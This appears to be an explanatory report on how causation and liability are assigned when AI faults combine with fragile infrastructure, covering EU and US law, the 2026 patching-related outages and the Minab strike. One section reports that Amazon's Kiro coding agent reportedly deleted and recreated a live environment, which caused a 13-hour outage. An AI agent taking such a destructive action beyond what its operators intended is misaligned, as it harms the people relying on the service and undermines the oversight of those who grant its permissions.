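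Article 13 treats third parties and victims differently. If a defective product and a third party's act or omission both cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. The directive gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security weakness in a product. If the victim is at fault, however, a court may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability, for instance when the victim carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

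In the blackout, the utility's neglect would therefore not reduce what the AI's manufacturer owed an injured customer. The customer would still have to show that the AI was defective. In deciding whether it was, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the AI, so a manufacturer that knew its software would run on old equipment could not assume perfect conditions. If technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove, the customer only has to show that the defect was a likely cause, and the court then presumes the causal link unless the manufacturer rebuts it.

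The directive covers a limited range of victims and losses. Only individual people can be injured persons, and their losses must result from death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to certain property or data. Some likely claims after the blackout would therefore succeed only under other laws:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies when a breathing machine at home loses power | Yes |
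| A power surge destroys a family's refrigerator | Yes |
| A power surge destroys a freelancer's laptop, used for work and at home | Yes, but not the loss of work data |
| A power surge destroys a company's factory machines | No |
| A shop loses a day's sales | No |

Businesses would probably suffer a large part of the loss in a major blackout, so the directive's strict rules would leave much of it to contracts and national negligence law. These may reduce a company's liability in ways the directive doesn't allow.

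The directive also does little about insolvency. If every liable business is bankrupt, countries may use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but don't have to create them. Small software firms can agree with a manufacturer that it will not recover money from them if their component is defective. This affects only how the businesses divide the cost, since the victim can still claim from either one.

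### Should liability follow causal contribution?

In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues that joint and several liability can make wrongdoers pay too much, and that a defendant should pay only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that tort law makes wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongfully cause.

Kaiserman's shares apply even when everyone agrees that both defendants caused the harm, whereas those in *Barker* reflected uncertainty about whether an employer had caused the disease at all. In an example he corrected in *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017), the relevant probabilities for two causes are 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 1.1, gives contributions of about 0.82 and 0.18. If the damages were 100, the defendants would owe about 82 and 18.

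This calculation works poorly when most of the harm comes from an interaction. On the imaginary network, neither the fault alone nor the ageing alone could have caused a loss of at least 50. If each probability is the chance of the loss with only that cause present, both are zero and the formula gives no answer. If the ageing alone had a 1% chance of causing such a loss and the fault alone had none, the utility would owe all the damages, even though fixing the AI would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

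Supporters of full liability can also appeal to corrective justice. If the AI had worked, the customers would have lost 20 instead of 100, so restoring them to that position requires a payment of 80. A payment of 33 or 45 would leave them worse off than if the company had done no wrong. This objection to dividing liability is stronger when the other cause is nobody's fault. If the network was weak because of the rock beneath it, the customers would bear the share of the damages assigned to the rock, even though the company had wrongfully released untested software.

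Full liability can still be harsh on a defendant. Victims tend to sue whoever can pay, so a wealthy AI company might have to pay for decades of neglect by a bankrupt utility. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann similarly thought it unfair to hold an employer liable for the whole disease when there was only a small chance that the employer had caused it.

Contribution between defendants answers much of this objection. If both companies can pay, the AI company recovers the utility's share and ends up paying only its own. The court still has to choose percentages that the facts of the blackout don't determine, but any mistake then affects only the wrongdoers. So full liability to the victim seems the better rule for indivisible harm that would not have happened without the defendant's wrong, with the percentages used only between defendants. The defendant then bears the risk that another wrongdoer is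 insolvent, which seems fairer than leaving that risk with an innocent victim.

The case for partial payment is stronger when the defendant may not have caused the harm at all. Wright and Puppe regard proportional liability as second-best justice for cases where causation is impossible to prove. They discuss *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), in which a New York court made manufacturers of the drug DES pay according to their shares of the market. A manufacturer could not avoid paying even by proving that its own pills had not harmed the person suing, since this would have upset the division. On that approach, an employer with a 15% chance of having caused a death might reasonably pay 15% of the damages. The percentage would reflect the probability that the employer caused the death, not the size of its contribution.

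## How has blame been assigned when AI met fragile systems?

On 16 November 2026, the fifth day of a run of computer failures in the United States, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed AI had caused them. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin had heard the theory from a technology industry contact he would not name. In the same interview, he called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, shared the contact's suspicion but doubted that anyone had fully investigated the incidents.

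A more specific explanation appeared two days later. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, described a chain of events in which AI found security flaws, organisations hurried to repair them, and the repairs overwhelmed their systems. The headline named only the first link in that chain. It also covered "the massive outages" as a group, although the organisations involved had given different explanations:

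| Outage | Explanation by early December | Is AI part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | A defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load | No |
| Nationwide halt to flights, 13 November | A badly installed or incompatible router, and slow detection | No |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Not in the bank's account, but yes in anonymous ones |
| Classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Maintenance, and the patching of a common program | Not in the NSA's account, but yes in anonymous ones |

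Tucker and Toropin (2026) describe two smaller cases in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. Apple said several of its services had failed after an internal update, and an internal systems outage at United Airlines delayed departing flights.

### Microsoft's dormant defect

Microsoft's email service and many related products were unreachable for many customers for almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, gives the sequence from the company's preliminary report:

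1. In July, Microsoft updated the servers that direct traffic to its email service. The update contained a defect that could exhaust a server's processor and memory. Load tests missed it because they focused on weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.
2. On 12 November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging product, moved onto the same servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service.
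3. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which failed in the same way. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.
4. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they restarted, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code.

The final version, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) of 20 November, adds peak North American traffic as a third condition. Microsoft considers all three conditions normal, even in combination, and says they would not have disrupted the service without the defect. The defect therefore passes the but-for test. If all three conditions were needed to trigger the defect, each of them also passes, although Microsoft treats them as background.

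Removing one condition might only have delayed the outage. If traffic had been lighter or capacity greater on 12 November, the defect would still have been there the next time traffic exceeded capacity, much as the heath hens would still have been on one island without the 1916 fire. Better automatic recovery would have shortened the outage but not prevented it.

The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem from the day before, but the final report attributed it to planned maintenance. This changes the obvious alternative to compare with what happened, because Microsoft could have scheduled maintenance, unlike an unexpected fault, for a quieter time.

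Microsoft said the outage had nothing to do with AI agents. AI could still have played some other role, since an engineer might have written the July update in response to a flaw that AI had found. Only the update's original work order could confirm or rule this out. But the outage doesn't fit the story of new AI overwhelming old machines, because the defect did more harm on newer machines.

### The router in El Dorado

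The nationwide halt to flights, or "ground stop", began on the afternoon of 13 November. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls long-distance traffic. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the ground stop. The FAA said that around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised its ageing equipment. It traced the attempts to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router.

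Over the next three weeks, the organisations involved proposed several causes. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and asked the manufacturer to modify its software. The router's maker had already said the device worked as the installer had configured it. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House panel on 1 December that the cause was a bad installation on a flawed fibre line, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris's configuration and poor monitoring of the network. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that he also admitted the FAA should have supervised the contractor better.

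These proposed causes affect different parts of the outcome:

| Replacement | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A correctly configured router | No flood of messages from El Dorado |
| Router software that tolerated the mismatch | No flood, even with the same installation |
| Newer air traffic equipment | The same flood, but perhaps less disruption |
| Monitoring that found the source quickly | A much shorter ground stop |
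| Closer supervision by the FAA | No flood, if an inspector had noticed the problem |

The first two rows show how L3Harris and the manufacturer could each blame something the other controlled. Either a different configuration or different software might have prevented the flood, so both could be but-for causes. Neither company's statement shows that its own part made no difference.

Monitoring could greatly affect the size of the harm, even though it had no role in starting the flood. CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026) reports that L3Harris took several hours to locate the source. Had it taken ten minutes, travellers might have had only a minor delay.

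Amarillo's role is still unclear. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked both sites, but this doesn't show whether either site alone could have brought it down. If Amarillo could have, removing only the El Dorado router would not have prevented the failure. Investigators would need to know when each site began sending messages and whether one triggered the other.

None of these explanations includes AI. They include both the old equipment and the attempt to replace it. L3Harris was moving the network to fibre because the copper lines had become "increasingly unsupportable". Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, which could settle some of the disagreement.

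### Hurried patches at a bank and a spy agency

The evidence that AI contributed is stronger for the other two outages. Lichtenberg reports that an outage at JPMorgan Chase disrupted online banking and payments for hours on 16 November and delayed transactions with other banks. Chase blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware, and an FBI official traced the failure to software the bank had released that day. The bank had restored normal service by the evening, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*.

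People who had heard private explanations of the outages linked them to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, summarises a report in The Washington Sun in which three anonymous people said that bank executives and the NSA had blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI models had found. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, adds that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so his staff may have been repeating what they heard in the same briefings, and the two reports may not be independent.

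These explanations could all be true of Chase, because a security patch can contain a bug and reach customers as part of a software release. But releases also contain new features and routine changes. To connect this release to AI, someone would have to identify the flaw it was meant to fix and show how the bank learned of it.

The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" when it commented on its own outage. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton later linked the outage to the patching of PHP, a program that many websites use. The two statements are compatible, since agencies often install patches during maintenance. Clayton's statement is better evidence of a patch's involvement than an anonymous briefing would be, but it leaves open whether AI had found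 the flaw in PHP.

Suppose the anonymous accounts are right about Chase. Whether AI made a difference then depends on what we imagine in its place:

| In place of what happened | Outage that day? | Security of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds the flaw | No | The flaw remains for attackers to find |
| A human finds it, and the bank hurries just as much | Yes | The same |
| AI finds it, and the bank tests the patch fully | Probably not | Exposed for longer |
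| AI finds it, but the bank's systems are easier to patch | Probably not | The same |

In the first row, AI is a but-for cause, while the second suggests that the hurry was the important factor. The third shows why organisations rushed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini interviewed, compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

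Whether that comparison holds depends on how dangerous it would have been to delay patching. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) gives one expert's count of 100,000 publicly disclosed software flaws in 2026, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited. At a rate of about 1.4%, most delays would do no harm. But a bank can't easily tell in advance which flaws attackers will use, and the rate is probably higher for serious flaws in important systems. AI may also raise the rate by making attacks easier.

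### Unrelated outages with a shared background

Officials repeatedly said that the outages were not related, while the experts in the Reuters article thought that a surge in patching was probably the underlying cause. Both could be right, because officials were mainly denying that one attacker or one failure had caused several outages, and the experts were describing a condition that makes outages more frequent everywhere. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the causes distinct but also said that patches sometimes caused short-term disruption.

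Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a security firm cited by Reuters. If each patch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, independently of the others, an organisation that installed 60 patches in a month would have a 0.6% chance of at least one such outage. With 1,200 patches, the chance would be about 11%, even though no individual patch would be more dangerous.

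Individual patches may also have become more dangerous. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, told Reuters that organisations often install emergency patches within hours and without full testing. Still, we can't infer what happened at Chase on a particular Monday from a higher rate of outages. People may also have looked for a single explanation because the failures came in the same week. Kitson's explanation, a combination of old systems and AI-driven repairs, seems plausible for the NSA and perhaps for Chase, but the later findings don't support it for Microsoft or the ground stop.

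### Kiro and the deleted environment

In the Amazon case, AI reportedly made the harmful change itself. The interruption, in December 2025, affected Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported the following February that engineers had been using Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that can make changes on a user's behalf. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, summarising what four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper, reports that Kiro determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the software ran, and that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

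Amazon disputed this, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the problem had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second such event. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected.

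TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the two accounts mostly fit together, because the interruption required both its choice to delete the environment and the excessive permissions that allowed it, just as the fire in wet wood needed two flames. The newspaper's sources emphasised the choice and Amazon emphasised the permissions, but the permissions being necessary doesn't show that the choice was not.

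Both sides' evidence has limits. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve the product.

### Could any tool have caused the same fault?

Amazon's main argument was that the same issue could occur "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is correct as a claim about what is possible, since anyone with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. Kyler Middleton, an engineer TechTarget interviewed, similarly said that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI.

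But to show that AI made no difference, Amazon would need a stronger claim, that whatever replaced Kiro *would* have done the same thing:

| In place of what reportedly happened | Interruption? |
|---|---|
| Kiro with narrower permissions | No, because the system would have refused the deletion |
| Kiro with a colleague reviewing its plan | Only if the colleague approved the deletion |
| An engineer doing the task by hand | Only if the engineer also chose to delete the environment |
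| A script written to delete and rebuild the environment | Yes |

The third row is the more natural comparison for working out what using an AI agent changed, though Amazon's argument relies on the last. Suppose an engineer with the same task would delete the environment once in 10,000 attempts, and Kiro would do so once in 100. Then 99% of the interruptions with Kiro would be extra, by the same calculation that gave Joe responsibility for a third of his neighbour's cold. If the engineer would also have done it once in 100 attempts, Amazon could fairly say that the AI had not raised the risk. Amazon has not published such figures, so when it calls the AI's involvement a "coincidence", it is making an unsupported claim about probabilities.

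The argument would also mean that no particular command could ever be the cause, since any sufficiently bad one could have exploited the permissions. A developer could equally argue that the permissions were irrelevant because a reckless agent would eventually have found some other weakness.

"User error" is also imprecise because it doesn't specify which user. It could mean a mistake by the engineer who ran Kiro, by whoever granted the permissions, or by managers who did not require a second person to check the work. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of employees to use Kiro weekly. Without that goal, the engineer might have chosen another tool, though no public evidence shows that the goal influenced the choice.

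Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This seems sensible because review could catch a human's mistakes as well as an agent's. Review was apparently not routine elsewhere either. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Judging by the experiments on abnormal causes, people are likely to notice an agent's unusual act rather than a missing safeguard when such gaps are this common.

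### The school in Minab

The stakes were far higher in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and there is less public evidence about how it happened. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at the school. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

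Up-to-date intelligence might have prevented the strike if it had shown that the building was a school and someone had checked it. If the warnings were about this building, heeding them could have taken it off the target list. If they were general warnings about old data, heeding them would have helped only if someone had then checked this building's record.

"Over-reliance on AI" is harder to test because it can mean several things. Human analysts using the same outdated record at the same speed might well have chosen the same target. If they had worked more slowly, they might have noticed the mistake or never reached the school that day. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, so pace should be part of the comparison. Each target could have been reviewed for longer than that, since many people can work in parallel and some targets may have been prepared long before.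 AI could have contributed by making a rapid campaign possible, even if it made no error about the school.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). But software can work as designed and still be a cause, as the FAA's new router could flood the network while following its configuration. If Maven accurately passed on a record that was years out of date, it was part of the process that led to the strike.

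Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. If Claude never processed information about the school, replacing it with another model would have changed nothing. If Claude summarised the record without mentioning how old it was, a model that flagged the date might have prompted a check. No public evidence favours either possibility. The human decision doesn't settle whether Claude contributed, because a strike can depend on both a person's approval and the information that led to it.

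### What records would an investigator need?

An ordinary incident log records what happened, but the disputes in these cases are about what would have happened otherwise. Investigators would need several kinds of record to answer that:

| Question | Records | Where the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which failure came first? | Logs from each device, with synchronised clocks | El Dorado and Amarillo |
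| Why did someone make the change? | The work order, the flaw it addressed, who or what found the flaw, and any deadline | Chase and the NSA |
| What did the AI do? | The model version, instructions, input data, outputs and commands | Kiro and Minab |
| What did the human know? | The information on screen, warnings, permissions, and the time of each approval | Kiro and Minab |
| Would an alternative have worked? | A copy of the system from before the change, and earlier test results | All the cases |

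Organisations often record that someone approved a change but not what that person saw. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that a person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. If so, the approver has no good way to make the decision. A saved copy of the screen would help investigators tell a careless approval from a poorly informed one. That distinction matters more for culpability than for causation, since the patch would have gone ahead either way.

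To test Kiro, investigators could restore a copy of the environment and give the agent the same task again, as the Causal Agent Replay tool does with single steps. One repeat would prove little, because agents can act differently each time. If Kiro had a 1% chance of choosing deletion, investigators would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 repeats, and would need about 300 repeats to reach 95%. They would then need to compare the results with what engineers or another tool did when given the same task. They would also need the version of the agent that was running in December 2025, so an update could make the test impossible unless the company had kept the old version.

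To test the claim about hurried patches, investigators would also need records of the patches that caused no trouble, so they could compare how often emergency patches and fully tested patches fail. If both fail equally often, the surge is dangerous because of the number of patches, and longer testing would not help much. If emergency patches fail ten times as often, haste is the larger problem.

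The organisations under suspicion usually hold the relevant records. Duffy said L3Harris had not provided its network test logs after the ground stop, which the company disputes. Marcus suggested outside researchers might be able to reconstruct some incidents from public logs. That could work for a failure visible on the internet, but Amazon's internal permissions and the target files for Minab are not public. For Minab, the most useful record might be the date on the information about the building, together with evidence of whether anyone who approved the strike could see it.

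## Who would be liable for an AI disaster that weak infrastructure made worse?

Even if investigators obtained every record they wanted after the blackout on the ageing network, the customers would still have to work out whom to sue. A real AI system for running a grid would probably involve more than one company. For example, a developer might train a general-purpose model, and a software firm, the deployer, might adapt it to control power flows. The utility that bought the system might have put off replacing its transformers, partly because a state regulator refused to let it charge customers for the work. The developer, deployer, utility and regulator would all have contributed to the loss of 70 that required both the AI fault and the ageing network, but American law makes some of them much easier to sue than others.

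### The developer's duty of care

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A customer who sued the developer would have to show four things:

1. The developer had a duty to take reasonable care.
2. It failed to take that care.
3. That failure caused the harm.
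4. The harm is of a kind that negligence law compensates.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone dies, is injured or loses property, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has one.

Whether the developer was negligent depends partly on the state of the network. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent, and judges still often describe reasonable care this way. Suppose a test costing $500,000 would remove a 2% chance of the AI fault, which adds $10 million to the loss on a sound network and $80 million on an ageing one. If 5% of the networks likely to use the model are ageing, the fault would add $13.5 million on average. The test would then prevent an expected loss of $270,000, so skipping it would not be negligent by this calculation. If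 half the networks are ageing, the test would prevent an expected loss of $900,000, and skipping it would be negligent. Widespread neglect by utilities can therefore raise the standard of care for the developer, if a careful developer would have known about the neglect.

A developer that should have expected outages usually can't escape liability for a severe blackout by showing that it expected only small ones. American courts usually ask only whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, rather than how severe it would be, which fits the thin-skull rule.

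The third requirement is harder to meet, because the carelessness has to be a cause of the blackout. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, thinks this will defeat many claims, because AI models are so opaque that a customer may be unable to show what a skipped test would have found. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. A jury could draw this inference against a developer that skipped tests for overloads on weak lines, but not against one that skipped only its tests for offensive language.

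Ramakrishnan also proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a case to a jury, even without other evidence of carelessness. A weak network could make it harder to agree on what counts as a malfunction. The command that spread a blackout across the ageing network would have caused only a few local outages on a sound one, and engineers there might have called it a minor error.

### Hackers, deployers and other intervening acts

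The developer might argue that the utility's neglect broke the connection between its own carelessness and the harm. Courts sometimes accept this argument when the other party's act came later and was extraordinary, but the utility's neglect came first. The transformers were already old when the developer released its model, so a careful developer should have expected the model to operate in a world that included them.

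Ramakrishnan imagines a university that later adapts a developer's model carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and misdiagnoses a patient as a result. The university may be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect such carelessness. Similarly, if a deployer removed a safeguard that would have kept weak lines within their limits, the developer would have a good defence.

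A criminal act is a weaker excuse when it is the danger that the defendant should have guarded against. In 2008, Florida's Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. By the same reasoning, a developer that stored a dangerous model carelessly could be liable if a thief used it to attack a grid. Ramakrishnan rejects the view of some in the industry that developers should never be liable for foreseeable misuse, but doesn't think they should be liable for all of it.

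### Is grid software a product?

The deployer would find it harder than the developer to plead ignorance, because it adapted the model for this utility and could have asked how old the equipment was. The customers could sue it for negligence. They might also sue under product liability, which can apply to every business that helped distribute a defective product.

Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in the United States, whereas the EU directive expressly includes it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida treated an AI chatbot as a product, but courts have disagreed about other kinds of software. The answer could affect who bears the burden of proof. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, once the customer shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company loses unless it proves that the design's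 benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider factors such as whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. The company would therefore have to justify not supplying the better AI, which would have protected weak lines and reduced the loss from 100 to 5.

Product liability covers only products that a business sells or otherwise distributes, so it probably wouldn't apply if the utility had built the system for its own use. The developer could also argue that its model was a sound component that the deployer had built into a defective system. Courts have been reluctant to hold component makers liable in that situation, partly because those makers can't easily insure against everything other companies might do with their parts.

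Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that no single rule will suit all AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the use and the type of harm. They also think courts can often judge whether a company acted reasonably, or whether its design was safe, without knowing how a model reached its decision. Under this approach, a court could treat the deployer's grid controller as a product and judge the developer's general-purpose model under negligence. Ramakrishnan is less enthusiastic about product liability, because it focuses jurors on the finished design rather than on procedures such as testing and security. That worry applies more to the developer than to the deployer, whose system did one job and had a design that engineers could compare with alternatives.

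### Why the utility and the state are harder to sue

The utility and the regulator had the most control over the weakness, but both have legal protections that the AI companies lack. Utilities' terms of service, which regulators approve, often exclude liability for interruptions unless the utility was grossly negligent.

Courts have also limited who can sue a utility. During the New York City blackout of 1977, a 77-year-old tenant fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. His landlord had the contract for electricity in the common areas. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the utility, Con Edison, owed the tenant no duty in those areas. The court wanted to keep liability for a city-wide blackout within manageable limits. But a grocery chain that was a direct customer had won damages for the same blackout after a jury found Con Edison grossly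 negligent.

Suing the regulator would be harder still. Governments are generally immune from lawsuits unless they consent to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims against the federal government for careless acts by its employees, but excludes policy choices such as how to spend a limited budget. Many states have similar exceptions. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the federal exception protected the government from residents' claims that the Army Corps of Engineers had worsened flooding during Hurricane Katrina by letting a shipping channel near New Orleans erode. A regulator's refusal to approve higher electricity prices would probably receive similar protection.

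These protections can leave customers paying for losses that weak infrastructure caused. Suppose a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the deployer, 40% to the utility and 20% to the state. Under several liability, in a state where juries can assign fault to immune parties, customers would collect 28 of the 70 from the two AI companies. If the utility was careless but not grossly negligent, customers would bear the other 42 themselves. Joint and several liability would let them collect the full 70 from either AI company, which might then be unable to recover anything from the utility or the state.

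### Lost sales and spoiled stock

Much of the loss from a blackout might not be recoverable from anyone by suing for negligence. American courts usually refuse to compensate "pure" economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat could not recover for the delay because they didn't own the boat.

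Suppose a power surge destroys a factory's machines. The owner can claim for the machines and usually for the profits lost while replacing them. If the factory next door loses power for just as many working days but its machines are unharmed, it will usually get nothing. A butcher whose meat spoils has a better claim than a hairdresser who has to cancel appointments, because the butcher's property was damaged.

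The rule protects defendants from an almost unlimited number of claims, which is a serious concern when an entire region loses power. But it also lets them avoid paying for much of the harm they cause. If 60 of the blackout's total loss of 100 is purely economic, the defendants can be liable in negligence for at most the other 40, however careless they were.

Ramakrishnan proposes an exception for AI behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. A developer could then be liable for carelessly releasing an AI sales agent that defrauds people. The exception wouldn't help the hairdresser, because overloading a power line by mistake is neither a crime nor an intentional tort. Businesses that depend on electricity would still have to rely on insurance or their contracts.

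### What "materially contribute" means in SB 53 and RAISE

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, regulate developers of the most powerful models. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, both laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of RAISE would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but amendments removed both phrases.

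The difference could matter for a model that is dangerous only on weak networks. If few networks are ageing, a developer could argue that a disaster was not a *probable* consequence of releasing the model, even though it was foreseeable. The developer could also argue that the worn transformers were the substantial factor. Denying that the model would materially contribute is harder, because the loss would be 20 instead of 100 without the fault. The current wording gives developers less room to ignore risks that depend on somebody else's neglect.

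Yet the definition might not cover the blackout at all. The model also has to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime if a human did it, with no meaningful human intervention;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A simple error in controlling a power line fits none of these, even if it causes more than $1 billion in damage.

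Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing risks that meet the definition. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. State attorneys general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

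These definitions don't create a right to damages. British courts use "material contribution" to help decide who must compensate a victim, but in these two laws a similar phrase only identifies the risks that developers must manage. RAISE expressly gives private individuals no right to sue under it. A customer would still need a claim in tort, though a developer's published plan might help prove what the developer knew.

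Federal law could change this arrangement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws.

### Strict liability for frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill published in July 2026, would go much further than either state law. It has no force unless a state legislature passes it. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. Catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

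The condition of a network could decide whether this rule applies. If the blackout were a hundred times larger and all the losses were property damage, the AI fault would cause a loss of exactly $1 billion on a sound network, through scattered local outages. This would not exceed the financial threshold and might not count as a significant disruption either. On an ageing network, the same fault would cause a loss of $10 billion, and the developer would be strictly liable.

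Under the bill, every developer in the "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable. A developer that paid could seek contribution from the others according to their "proportionate causal contribution". The bill lists factors for judges to consider, such as how close each developer's actions were to the harm, but gives no formula. If one company's base model and another's later training were both necessary for the disaster, causation alone would not determine each company's share of the liability.

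The bill gives the developer no right of contribution from the utility. It exempts deployers and users from liability, although customers could still sue them under other laws. A developer might try to recover from the utility under the state's general rules on contribution, but the utility's usual protections could defeat that claim. The bill also cancels any contract that requires another party to reimburse a frontier developer for this liability. The utility therefore couldn't agree in advance to cover the extra damage caused by its worn equipment, and the developer would usually bear that loss.

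Developers could reasonably object to paying for decades of neglect of a network they never owned. Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that strict liability charges developers for all the harm their models do, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A developer might therefore refuse to supply ageing networks, including those where AI control would prevent more blackouts than it caused.

Supporters can reply that the developer chose to enter a dangerous business and is better able to insure against disaster than a household. It could also charge utilities with weak networks more, since the bill forbids reimbursement but not higher prices. But these points don't justify protecting a negligent utility from a claim by the developer afterwards, and a right of contribution from the utility would not reduce what the victims received.

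### A shield for developers that publish safety plans

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would instead reduce developers' liability. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it also met conditions that involve publishing safety and security protocols and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

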